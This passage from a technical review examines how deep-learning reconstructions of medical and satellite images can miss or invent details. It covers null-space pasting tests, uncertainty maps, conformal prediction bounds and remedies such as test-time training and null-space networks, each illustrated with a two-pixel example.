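The second method starts from a finished reconstruction z and a specific worry, such as whether the network has missed a cyst. It requires a known linear forward operator. After checking that z agrees with y, the user takes a cyst from another patient's scan and moves it to the place in question. The detail d is the difference between the moved cyst and z in that region, and zero elsewhere. The computer then keeps only the null-space part of d,

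d_null = d − A⁺Ad

and adds it to z, blending the edges. For a single-coil MRI scan this means computing the Fourier coefficients of d, setting the measured ones to zero and transforming back. The altered image fits the measurements about as well as z does, apart from small errors due to the blending.

If the altered image looks realistic and clearly contains a cyst, the scan cannot rule out a cyst. If the cyst has vanished or no longer resembles any anatomy, a reconstruction consistent with the scan data would not have missed a real cyst, because the scan would have recorded too much of it. The user can also paste flat tissue over a suspicious structure to test whether the network might have added a structure that isn't there.

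Take the two-pixel instrument that measures only the sum, and a reconstruction of (3,3).

| Change the user tries | Null-space part | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| More contrast, (2,−2) | (2,−2) | (5,1) |
| Both pixels brighter, (2,2) | (0,0) | (3,3) |
| First pixel brighter, (2,0) | (1,−1) | (4,2) |

The first change survives intact, so the network may have missed it, but the second disappears, so the network cannot have missed that one. The third row shows a weakness of the method, because only half of the extra brightness survives, which suggests that the first pixel cannot be 5. In fact (5,1) fits the reading, since its darker second pixel compensates for the brighter first one. Similarly, if a lesion added to a scan does not survive intact, the test rules out the lesion with everything around it unchanged, but not the lesion together with a compensating change in nearby tissue.

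In the eightfold accelerated brain scans described earlier, the pasted pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain) looked realistic but left no trace in the U-Net's reconstruction. The measurements were practically the same with and without the cyst, so another network would not reliably recover it either.

The mass, by contrast, could not be hidden without changing its appearance. Iagaru and colleagues were unsure whether the altered mass still passed as a real abnormality. The U-Net's reconstruction contained no trace of the altered mass either, so if it did pass as real, the network had left out something potentially important.

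The satellite examples fall into the same two groups. Replacing intact buildings with dilapidated ones barely changed the coarse pixels, so no software can tell the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. An attempt to remove a group of houses failed, and the projection only blurred them, so a user can trust that something like houses stands there.

Pasting also let Iagaru and colleagues measure how the distance between two images relates to a network's error, which the failed search had prevented. Brain ventricles sit in nearly the same place in most people, so a computer could cut them out with a fixed rectangle and swap them between scans 2,000 times. The researchers kept 1,686 pairs after dropping those with measurements too far apart, those with inconsistent reconstructions and those for which the U-Net's two outputs differed too much for the size of the detail. The last filter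 favours cases in which the network treated both scans alike. In the remaining pairs, the larger of the two errors was usually greater than half the distance between the images, but comparable to it, and sometimes exceeded the whole distance. The U-Net seldom returned the average of the two images, and its output typically matched neither. A user could therefore treat the distance as a rough guide to how large an error might be, but not as an upper limit.

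This method can test for the cyst only after somebody suggests it as a possibility. The following checks don't require this, because they look for signs of a problem in how the network behaves.

### Sensitivity to added noise

Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, ran a network twice, once on the measurements y and once with a little random noise v added, and calculated

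L = ‖Φ(y + v) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖v‖

where Φ is the network. This is a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant. They propose that a hospital set a limit on L and send any scan above it to a different reconstruction method.

Their main network was a version of AUTOMAP trained on 50,000 brain images and tested on 5,000 other brain images and 5,000 knee images. It received a full set of Fourier coefficients, so there was no null space. Apart from the effect of noise, any errors it made on the knee images were therefore in information that its input contained.

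The Lipschitz-based measure, L, separated knees from brains with an AUC of 0.88. A second measure, the variance across four outputs computed with different added noise, reached 0.999. Bhutto and colleagues attribute the higher figure to L in their abstract but to the variance in their results. They scaled the noise to the strength of the measurements, and the variance, unlike L, is not divided by the size of the noise, so some of its success may reflect differences in overall brightness between the two collections.

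Knee scans are also easy to detect, because anyone can see that they show a knee and because they came from different scanners and used different scan settings. A brain scan with one unfamiliar lesion would be a much better test.

To be useful for a single scan, L must track the error. It did so on brain images, where the rank correlation between L and the mean absolute error was 0.85 (1 means that both put the images in the same order). On knee images, the correlation fell to 0.44. Some knee images had a low L and a large error, the combination a hospital would most want to avoid. These images were bright and filled the whole frame, unlike the training images.

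For example, the averaging network's output changes by the same amount for a given v whether the two readings are (3,3) or (5,1), so L is the same for the image it reconstructs correctly and the one it gets wrong.

### Interval networks

A sensitivity score gives one number for the whole image. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to map where the reconstruction may be wrong. The method takes a trained network and replaces the fixed weights in its later layers with ranges. If an input is 2 and its weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer takes that range as its input. The final layer gives every pixel a lower bound x̲ and an upper bound x̄.

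Training adjusts the ranges to minimise

Σ max(x − x̄, 0)² + max(x̲ − x, 0)² + β(x̄ − x̲)

over the pixels of the training images. The first two terms penalise a true value x outside the range and the third penalises wide ranges, with β setting the balance. The width x̄ − x̲ is the uncertainty. It tends to grow with unusually strong inputs (an input of 5 to the same weight gives a range of 1.0 instead of 0.4), which is one plausible reason why it would respond to unfamiliar objects. A faint lesion would not get this help.

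For the main test, Macdonald and colleagues simulated CT scans with a 30-degree wedge of directions missing. They placed the silhouette of a dove at random in each of 330 images of a patient not used in training. They compared their method with two others. One, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network on each of several runs and takes the variance of the outputs. The other trains the network to output its own estimate of the variance at each pixel. In a second task, removing noise from photographs, the unfamiliar feature was a different kind of noise in half of the image. The figures are correlations between the change in the uncertainty map and the area they had altered.

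| Method | Dove in CT | Unfamiliar noise in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Estimated variance | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The interval network was clearly the best of the three at locating the dove. But the correlations use the change in uncertainty between an image with the dove and the same image without it, and a radiologist has only one scan. The uncertainty map of a single scan may also show high values for other reasons, and the dove would have to stand out from those areas. A map also gets a high correlation for marking the dove whether or not the network reconstructed it correctly, so the correlations measure how well a map detects unfamiliar objects more than how well it detects errors.

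### Repeated samples

A diffusion model offers an uncertainty map almost for free. The user runs it many times on the same measurements and calculates, for each pixel, how much the results vary. Where they agree, the image is supposed to be reliable. The justification is Bayes' rule, which *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) gives for inverse problems as

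p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

Here p(x) is the prior and p(y|x) indicates how well an image explains the measurements. Their product is proportional to the posterior p(x|y), which an ideal model would sample from.

If p(x) is zero for every image with a certain detail, the product is zero too, whatever the measurements. Every sample then lacks the detail, and the map shows no uncertainty about it. If the prior is small but not zero, the measurements can outweigh it. Suppose the prior gives (3,3) a probability of 99% and (5,1) a probability of 1%, and the instrument measures both pixels and reads exactly (5,1). With noise of 1 in each reading, these readings are e⁴, or about 55, times as probable if the true image is (5,1), which raises the probability of (5,1) to 36%. With noise of 0.5, the factor is nearly nine million, and (5,1) is almost certain.

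If the instrument measures only the sum, both images fit the reading equally well, so the probability of (5,1) stays at 1%. A user who draws 32 samples then has a 72% chance of never seeing (5,1), and needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If its prior probability is zero, it will never appear in the samples.

The residual can still reveal the error if the instrument recorded the detail. If the instrument did not record it, the samples are all wrong even though they agree with one another and with the data.

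Real priors are often less rigid than this. *Likelihood-Scheduled Score-Based Generative Modeling for Fully 3D PET Image Reconstruction* (2024) tested a diffusion model on PET, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. The researchers inserted a bright lesion, unlike anything in the training images, where grey and white matter meet. The diffusion model recovered it well, while a network trained on matched pairs of measurements and images did notably worse. Presumably the prior gave such lesions some probability, and the measurements were informative enough to recover this one. In a separate test, repeated samples varied less in shape and looked more like the true image when the scanner had recorded more radiation, as they should.

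*Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) goes further, arguing that when the truth lies outside the training range, a diffusion model has to extrapolate and its samples spread out, so a large total variance is itself a warning. That may well describe some trained networks, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule. In the earlier calculation, with a typical training contrast of 0.1 and noise of 0.2, an ideal model's samples had a spread of 0.09 when the measured contrast was 4. The spread is the same when the measured contrast is 0.1, because the formula for the spread does not include the measured contrast.

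Diffusion models also fall short of the ideal because they use approximations to combine the prior with the measurements. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared several of them on an artificial problem with an exactly known posterior. Some missed the less probable of two groups of solutions, and some sampled only a small part of the right region, which makes a result look more certain than it is. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) found that common approximations can make the spread too small or too large during sampling. The samples may then include typical training images that the measurements rule out, even when the forward operator is linear and the solutions form a single group.

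Samples may differ from one another and all be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues examined 11 runs of the satellite diffusion model on coarse images into which they had pasted a detail. The content of the outputs could vary between runs, yet every output could still differ from the image taken as the truth.

A user who suspects a particular fault in the prior can test for it directly. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, add an unknown for the strength of each suspected discrepancy and estimate it along with the image. They note that many ways of adapting a prior to a single observation work only if the data and the prior conflict enough. Those methods therefore fail for details in the null space, which produce no conflict.

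### Conformal prediction

None of these uncertainty estimates comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by checking the estimates against held-out images whose true versions are known. It works with any network and requires no assumption about what the images look like.

Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, used it to put a limit on an unknown score such as PSNR. In their method:

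1. A first model reconstructs each of n held-out scans, and a second draws 32 samples for each.
2. A computer scores the reconstruction against every sample, as if the sample were the truth, and takes a pessimistic value from the 32 scores as its estimate.
3. It also calculates the real score from the true image, and finds the smallest safety margin λ for which the share of held-out images that do worse than the estimate less λ is at most α − (1 − α)/n.
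4. For a new scan, it repeats step 2 and subtracts λ.

With an error rate α of 10% and 99 held-out images, the allowed share is 9 in 99. The real score of a new scan is then better than the limit at least 90% of the time. If the samples are poor, λ is larger, but the guarantee still holds.

In a simulation on fastMRI knee scans, Wen and colleagues used such a limit to decide when to stop scanning. They began at 16-fold acceleration and added measurements until the limit was good enough. The average acceleration was 4.0, compared with 2 for a fixed limit that ignored the individual scan. The limit held for 93.2% of the accepted images, slightly below the 95% they had set. The guarantee covers all scans at a given acceleration, and may not hold for the subset that a stopping rule accepts.

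Other versions, such as *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022), put a range around each pixel's value. A network learns a low and a high value for every pixel using a lopsided penalty, which at the 95% level penalizes a guess that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The held-out images then determine how far to widen the ranges. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (2025) notes that widening the range by the same amount for every pixel makes the ranges wider than necessary. *CHEM* (2025) puts ranges around wavelet coefficients instead of pixels to find textures that may be hallucinated.

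If a guarantee allows 10% of pixels to fall outside their ranges, every pixel of a lesion that covers 0.1% of the image can fall outside its range. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore puts the range around the answer to a clinical question, in this case a classifier's score for a torn meniscus in the knee. The paper notes that maps of pixel variation are hard to relate to the diagnosis.

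All these guarantees require the new scan and the held-out scans to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) states the underlying lemma for exchangeable data. If a hospital calibrates on healthy volunteers and then scans patients, the lemma no longer applies and the true error rate is no longer guaranteed.

Wen and colleagues tested a mild mismatch between calibration and test images. They calibrated the limits on slices from the centre of the knee, aiming for them to hold 90% of the time, and tested them on slices up to ten positions towards the edge. The limit on PSNR held at the target rate until about the seventh position, then less often. For LPIPS, a score based on the responses of a pretrained recognition network, the rate declined slightly with distance. For SSIM and a fourth score, it stayed well above 90%.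 These results are encouraging, but the reconstruction network had trained on whole knees, including the edges, so the test images differed from the calibration data but contained nothing that was absent from the network's training data.

Even if the data were exchangeable, *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) warns clinicians that the guarantee is an average over patients and may not hold for a particular one. Suppose one patient in 100 has a rare tumour and the hospital calibrates on a fair sample of its patients. A 90% guarantee can hold even if the range is wrong for every patient with the tumour, as long as it is right for 91% of the others.

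*Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) estimates the errors from measurements alone, without true images. A hospital could then calibrate on its own recent patients instead of a public collection, which would reduce the mismatch. But two images that differ only in the null space have the same noiseless measurements, so this calibration cannot measure how often a network gets null-space details wrong.

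## Experiments with remedies

To improve unreliable reconstructions, researchers have tried changing the images that a network trains on, adjusting the network to each new scan, and forcing its output to agree with the scanner's measurements. Any of these methods may recover a detail that the scanner recorded, but they can only change the network's guess about a detail that the scanner missed.

### Training without lesions, and with more variety

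The letters in the early experiments did not resemble real lesions, and the training data may have included abnormalities like those in the knee tests. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) came closer to testing realistic lesions of a kind absent from the training data. Using annotations of the fastMRI brain scans, they collected about 4,500 training images from scans labelled normal for age and 2,500 that showed an abnormality. They trained a U-Net, a VarNet and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) on the healthy images alone, then on both sets together.

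The networks were tested on fourfold accelerated scans with abnormalities, and SSIM was calculated only inside the abnormal region. The networks trained only on healthy brains did essentially as well as the others, both for abnormalities covering up to 1% of the image and for larger ones. For VarNet, the average SSIM for small abnormalities was about 0.948 with either training set. Neither version did consistently better on the few that both reconstructed poorly.

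Lin and Heckel suggest that reconstruction networks learn local patterns, and that the patterns in a lesion also occur elsewhere in healthy brains. But Cohen, Luck and Honari's L1 network, also trained without tumours, made large errors on them. This may be because the L1 network had a different task. It had to predict how bright a tumour would be in another type of image, which it could not learn from healthy brains. In reconstruction, the scanner measures the lesion's brightness directly.

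The result is reassuring about common abnormalities at moderate acceleration, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones, because an average can hide a few bad failures and SSIM can miss differences that a radiologist would see. The healthy images came from several scanners and included several contrast types. Lin and Heckel did not repeat the lesion test with a narrower healthy set, so the result does not show how much that variety mattered.

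A separate experiment tested the effect of more varied training data by training networks on 13 collections with 413,000 image slices in total. On four other collections, these networks did better than networks trained only on fastMRI knees or brains, and they did no worse on fastMRI itself. They usually fell short of networks trained on data from the same collection as the test images. These gains were measured with whole-image scores.

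Training on more varied measurements also helped slightly. A U-Net trained on scans at two-, four-, eight- and sixteenfold acceleration reached an SSIM of 0.912 on threefold scans, which were absent from its training data. The best network trained at only one of those accelerations reached 0.906, and one trained on threefold scans reached 0.921.

Lin and Heckel also used a pretrained recognition network to find the most similar training image for each test image. The closer these matches were on average, the better the reconstructions. More varied training data therefore seems to help largely because fewer test images are unfamiliar. This gives less reason to expect improvement for a detail that is still unlike anything in the larger training set.

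Long training can undo some of the benefit. As a U-Net trained on one type of brain image, its results on knees got worse after the fifteenth pass through the training set, while its results on brains kept improving slightly. Stopping early has almost no downside. Collecting more varied training data is harder, because each training image requires a complete scan.

### Training on details that the network erases

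Another approach is to search for details that a network loses and train it on them. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues proposed this for knee MRI in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020). The same group then tested it on real lesions in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). They considered that a detail might be missing either because the fast scan had lost it completely, or because the scan had recorded it faintly and the training images seldom contained anything like it. More training can reliably help only in the second case.

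Their method adds small random shapes to the training images, simulates the fast scan and looks for the shapes that the network reconstructs worst. The training loss then weights the error around each shape ten times as heavily as the ordinary loss for the whole image. For comparison, they trained other networks with the extra weight on real lesions that a radiologist had marked.

The researchers tested the networks by adding 11 shapes of 10 pixels each to every test image, one at a time, and keeping the shape with the largest error. They counted this shape as lost if the normalised error around it exceeded 0.25. I-RIM is an iterative network that had won a fastMRI competition for knee scans.

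| Network | Acceleration | Ordinary training: shapes lost | Trained on added shapes | Trained on real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Fourfold | 88.9% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| U-Net | Eightfold | 93.0% | 13.4% | 93.0% |
| I-RIM | Fourfold | 10.6% | 0.01% | 17.4% |
| I-RIM | Eightfold | 91.0% | 2.9% | 92.8% |

These percentages count images in which the network lost at least one of 11 shapes, so they overstate how often it lost a typical shape. If every shape were equally likely to disappear, independently of the others, the U-Net's 88.9% would correspond to losing about 18% of shapes, and I-RIM's 10.6% to about 1%.

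Retraining did not change what the scans measured, so the sharp fall in losses is good evidence that the scans had recorded most of these shapes and the networks had discarded them. Retraining reduced overall quality only slightly. At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net's SSIM fell from 0.7213 to 0.7192.

Real lesions benefited much less. Calivá and colleagues calculated the normalised squared error inside 157 marked regions of the test scans:

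| Training | U-Net, fourfold | U-Net, eightfold | I-RIM, fourfold | I-RIM, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0521 | 0.0923 | 0.0465 | 0.0709 |
| Added shapes | 0.0528 | 0.0910 | 0.0457 | 0.0711 |
| Real lesions | 0.0544 | 0.0885 | 0.0423 | 0.0642 |

Training on the added shapes changed the error by less than 2% in either direction. Training on real lesions reduced I-RIM's error by about 9% at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration, but it improved the U-Net at eightfold and made it worse at fourfold. It did not make the networks better at preserving the artificial shapes. Each kind of training helped mainly with the kind of detail it included, which limits its value for unanticipated lesions.

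Calivá and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise lesions in small patches. In the eightfold U-Net images, it missed 39.9% of abnormal patches when the U-Net had ordinary training, 38.0% when the U-Net was trained on added shapes and 32.1% when it was trained on real lesions. In images from complete scans, the classifier missed 21.6%. With smaller patches, it found more of the abnormal ones in fourfold U-Net images than in complete scans, but it also raised more false alarms. Its counts are therefore a poor substitute for a radiologist's reading. The radiologist who inspected the reconstructions saw only slight improvements.

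Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the search can take a lot of computation and may not find the worst shape. Training on real lesions avoids the search, but a radiologist has to mark them first.

### Test-time training

A network can also keep learning after it reaches the hospital. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, adjust its parameters separately for every new scan:

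1. During ordinary training, penalise the difference between the output and the true image, and also the difference between the output's simulated measurements and the real ones.
2. For a new scan, set aside a random fraction of the measurements.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the simulated measurements fit the remaining ones.
4. Stop when the error on the set-aside measurements starts to rise, which suggests that the network is beginning to fit noise.

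Suppose a two-pixel network multiplies the measured contrast by a parameter w, and training on equal pixels has set w to 0. Given readings of (5,1), it returns (3,3), leaving a residual of (2,−2). Increasing w to 1 removes the residual and restores (5,1). If the instrument measures only the sum of the pixels, the residual is already zero, so minimizing it leaves w unchanged.

In a real network, changing the parameters to fit the measured coefficients also changes the values the network fills in for the skipped ones. Those values may improve too, but there are no measurements to check them against.

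Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues tested a U-Net on four kinds of unfamiliar scan. The SSIM scores were:

| Training data → test data | Mismatched training | Mismatched, with test-time training | Matched training | Matched, with test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees → brains | 0.8521 | 0.9225 | 0.9187 | 0.9234 |
| fastMRI knees → Stanford knees | 0.6830 | 0.7226 | 0.7164 | 0.7268 |
| One brain contrast → another | 0.8506 | 0.9067 | 0.9026 | 0.9086 |
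| Fourfold → twofold acceleration | 0.8385 | 0.9176 | 0.9004 | 0.9192 |

The method closed 87% to 99% of the gap between mismatched and matched training. It also improved the networks with matched training, so part of the gain is unrelated to unfamiliar images.

A fifth test used the finely detailed knee images that had been hardest to reconstruct in earlier work. A network trained on similar images did no better, so test-time training had almost no gap to close, and it slightly lowered the score, from 0.6861 to 0.6806.

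All these scores cover the whole image. The adjustment might not help with a small lesion, because the lesion contributes so little to the measurement error that the adjustment could stop before it appears. ConvDecoder, which also fits a network to one scan at a time, lost small bright squares for this reason.

The method needs a separate optimisation for each scan, which Lin and Heckel say takes a lot of computation. It also produces a slightly different network for every patient, so a hospital cannot test one fixed version in advance.

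### Adapting a generative prior

Researchers can also adapt a diffusion model during reconstruction by adjusting its parameters to reduce the residual. Like test-time training, this works only when the prior conflicts with the measurements, and details in the null space do not cause such a conflict.

Another option is to keep the generator unchanged but let the reconstruction deviate from the images it can produce. Auras and colleagues describe a method that allows small deviations and penalises those that are not sparse. Suppose a generator can produce only (z,z), the instrument reads the two pixels as (5,1), and the penalty is 0.1 for each unit of deviation. With half the squared misfit as the data term, the best fit is (4.9,1.1), the same answer that sparse regularisation gave. Without the deviation, the best fit would be (3,3). If the instrument measures only the sum of the pixels, the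 method still returns (3,3), because any contrast between them would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

Patch-based priors model small pieces of an image rather than the whole image. Auras and colleagues explain that this makes training easier, since a few complete images yield many patches. It may also help with unfamiliar details, because a prior that models only small pieces cannot rule out a new arrangement of them.

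In the two-pixel example, a prior on single pixels captures the usual range of brightness but not the rule that the pixels are equal. It leaves accurate readings of (5,1) almost unchanged. If only the sum of 6 is measured, the average reconstruction is still (3,3), but separate samples vary widely and may come close to (5,1), so a user would at least see that the contrast was uncertain. Ordinary images are noisier with this prior, because one that included the equality rule could have averaged the two readings.

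Lin and Heckel's success with healthy training images gives some reason to expect local priors to work on lesions. However, in the PET experiment, a diffusion model recovered an unfamiliar bright lesion without adaptation. A convincing test would therefore compare the same diffusion model with and without adaptation on the same small lesions.

### Enforcing agreement with the measurements

Test-time training encourages a network to agree with the measurements, but some designs guarantee it. In *Regularizing Instabilities in Image Reconstruction Arising from Learned Denoisers*, Nayak (2022) describes the null-space network, which starts from a classical reconstruction x₀ and returns

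x₀ + (I − A⁺A)N(x₀)

where N is the trained network and I leaves an image unchanged. The factor I − A⁺A keeps only the null-space part of what the network adds. The simulated measurements of the output are therefore the same as those of x₀, and the network cannot remove any recorded pattern that x₀ preserved.

If the instrument measures both pixels, the null space is empty and the output is x₀, for example (4.9,1.1) from sparse regularisation. If it measures only the sum, x₀ is (3,3) and the network can still add (2,−2), whether or not the contrast is real. The guarantee also prevents the network from removing noise from the recorded patterns, so the classical method has to do that.

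Nayak prefers a method that does not require a special network. It takes a weighted average of a classical reconstruction and a learned one:

(1 − β) × classical + β × learned

If both pixels are measured, and the classical method returns (4.9,1.1) while the network returns (3,3), averaging the two with a β of 0.5 gives (3.95,2.05), which restores about half of the contrast the network erased. Averaging can also weaken an invented detail. If only the sum is measured and the network wrongly returns (5,1) for a true image of (3,3), averaging its output with the classical result of (3,3) gives (4,2). But if (5,1) were correct, the same calculation would halve the true contrast.

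Nayak proves that such a combination can be stable, and that it approaches the pseudo-inverse solution as the noise disappears, provided the network's contribution shrinks to zero. For an accelerated MRI scan on a single coil, the pseudo-inverse sets every skipped coefficient to zero, which leaves ghosts and streaks. The guarantee helps against instability, but shrinking the network's contribution all the way to zero would discard its useful guesses along with the harmful ones.

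ACID, a method by Wu and co-workers, combines a trained network, sparse regularisation and repeated corrections based on the residual. Repetition can restore a recorded detail that the network weakens. For example, a network that keeps a fifth of the measured contrast returns 0.8 from a contrast of 4 and leaves 3.2 in the residual. Applying the network to the residual recovers a fifth of that, or 0.64, for a total of 1.44. After ten rounds the total is 3.57. Repetition also brings back noise, which sparse regularisation can help to suppress. Repetition alone would not help if the network removed the contrast completely, because it would remove it from the residual too.

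A design offers less protection if it compares its image with the measurements but doesn't force the two to agree. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) designed noise and rotations to alter the parts of an image that matter for diagnosis. VarNet, which compares its image with the measurements in every round, was about as sensitive to these disturbances as a simpler U-Net, and both could lose diagnostic information.

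### Training with added noise

Adding random noise to the training measurements takes little extra computation, and it made Genzel and colleagues' unrolled network much less sensitive to perturbations. But training with too much noise can cause a network to leave out a faint detail that the scanner recorded.

For the instrument that records the sum of two pixels and one hundredth of their difference (the contrast), the exact inverse multiplies the second reading by 100, so an error of 0.02 in that reading changes the reconstructed contrast by 2. If the training images have contrasts of typical size 4 and the training noise is 0.1, the best linear method multiplies the reading by only about 14, and the same error changes the contrast by 0.28. However, this method also shrinks a true contrast of 4 to 0.55.

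If the scanner's real noise is also 0.1, little is lost, because a reading of 0.04 was unreliable anyway. If the real noise is 0.001, the reading determines the contrast to within about 0.1, but training has caused the network to erase that contrast. The added noise therefore needs to match the scanner's real noise.

Iagaru and colleagues argue from their theorem on stable methods that added noise does not protect against hallucination. They concede that it may reduce a network's accuracy and that a less accurate network may avoid detail transfer. The theorem establishes that certain errors must remain possible, not how common they are, so added noise could still reduce the number of false details on a particular scanner. Showing this would require counting the false details, not just measuring a lower sensitivity.

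### More or different measurements

The remedies give the following results when the true image is (5,1) and the test readings have negligible noise. The averaging network is the starting point.

| Method | Both pixels measured | Only the sum measured |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging network | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Linear method trained on varied contrasts (typical size 2, training noise 0.2) | (4.98,1.02) | (3,3) |
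| Test-time training, run to a perfect fit | (5,1) | (3,3) |
| Null-space network after sparse regularisation | (4.9,1.1) | (3,3), plus any contrast the network adds |
| Equal blend of averaging network and sparse regularisation | (3.95,2.05) | (3,3) |

All the remedies help when the instrument records the contrast, but none can determine the contrast from the sum alone. A network trained mostly on images like (5,1) would return the right answer in the last column but the wrong one for (3,3). A better prior makes reconstructions correct more often, but it can't guarantee that any particular one is correct.

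Iagaru and colleagues conclude that avoiding these errors requires changing the forward problem so that fewer possible images fit each measurement. Their forward problem includes both the scanner and the set of possible images. Narrowing that set risks excluding a real abnormality, but taking more measurements reduces the ambiguity without that risk.

In the knee experiment, which used real lesions, retraining reduced error much less than a slower scan did. The best retraining reduced the error inside the marked regions by about 9%. With ordinary training, scanning at fourfold instead of eightfold acceleration reduced it by 44% for the U-Net and 34% for I-RIM. The slower scan collects roughly twice as many measurements, so the patient spends longer in the scanner.

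The choice of added measurements also matters. In the two-by-two image, measuring the row and column sums again would reduce noise but not reveal the chequerboard, whereas measuring one diagonal would reveal it. For a suspected lesion, a scan that records different stripes, or another type of image in which the lesion has more contrast, may therefore confirm or rule out the lesion sooner than repeating the original scan.
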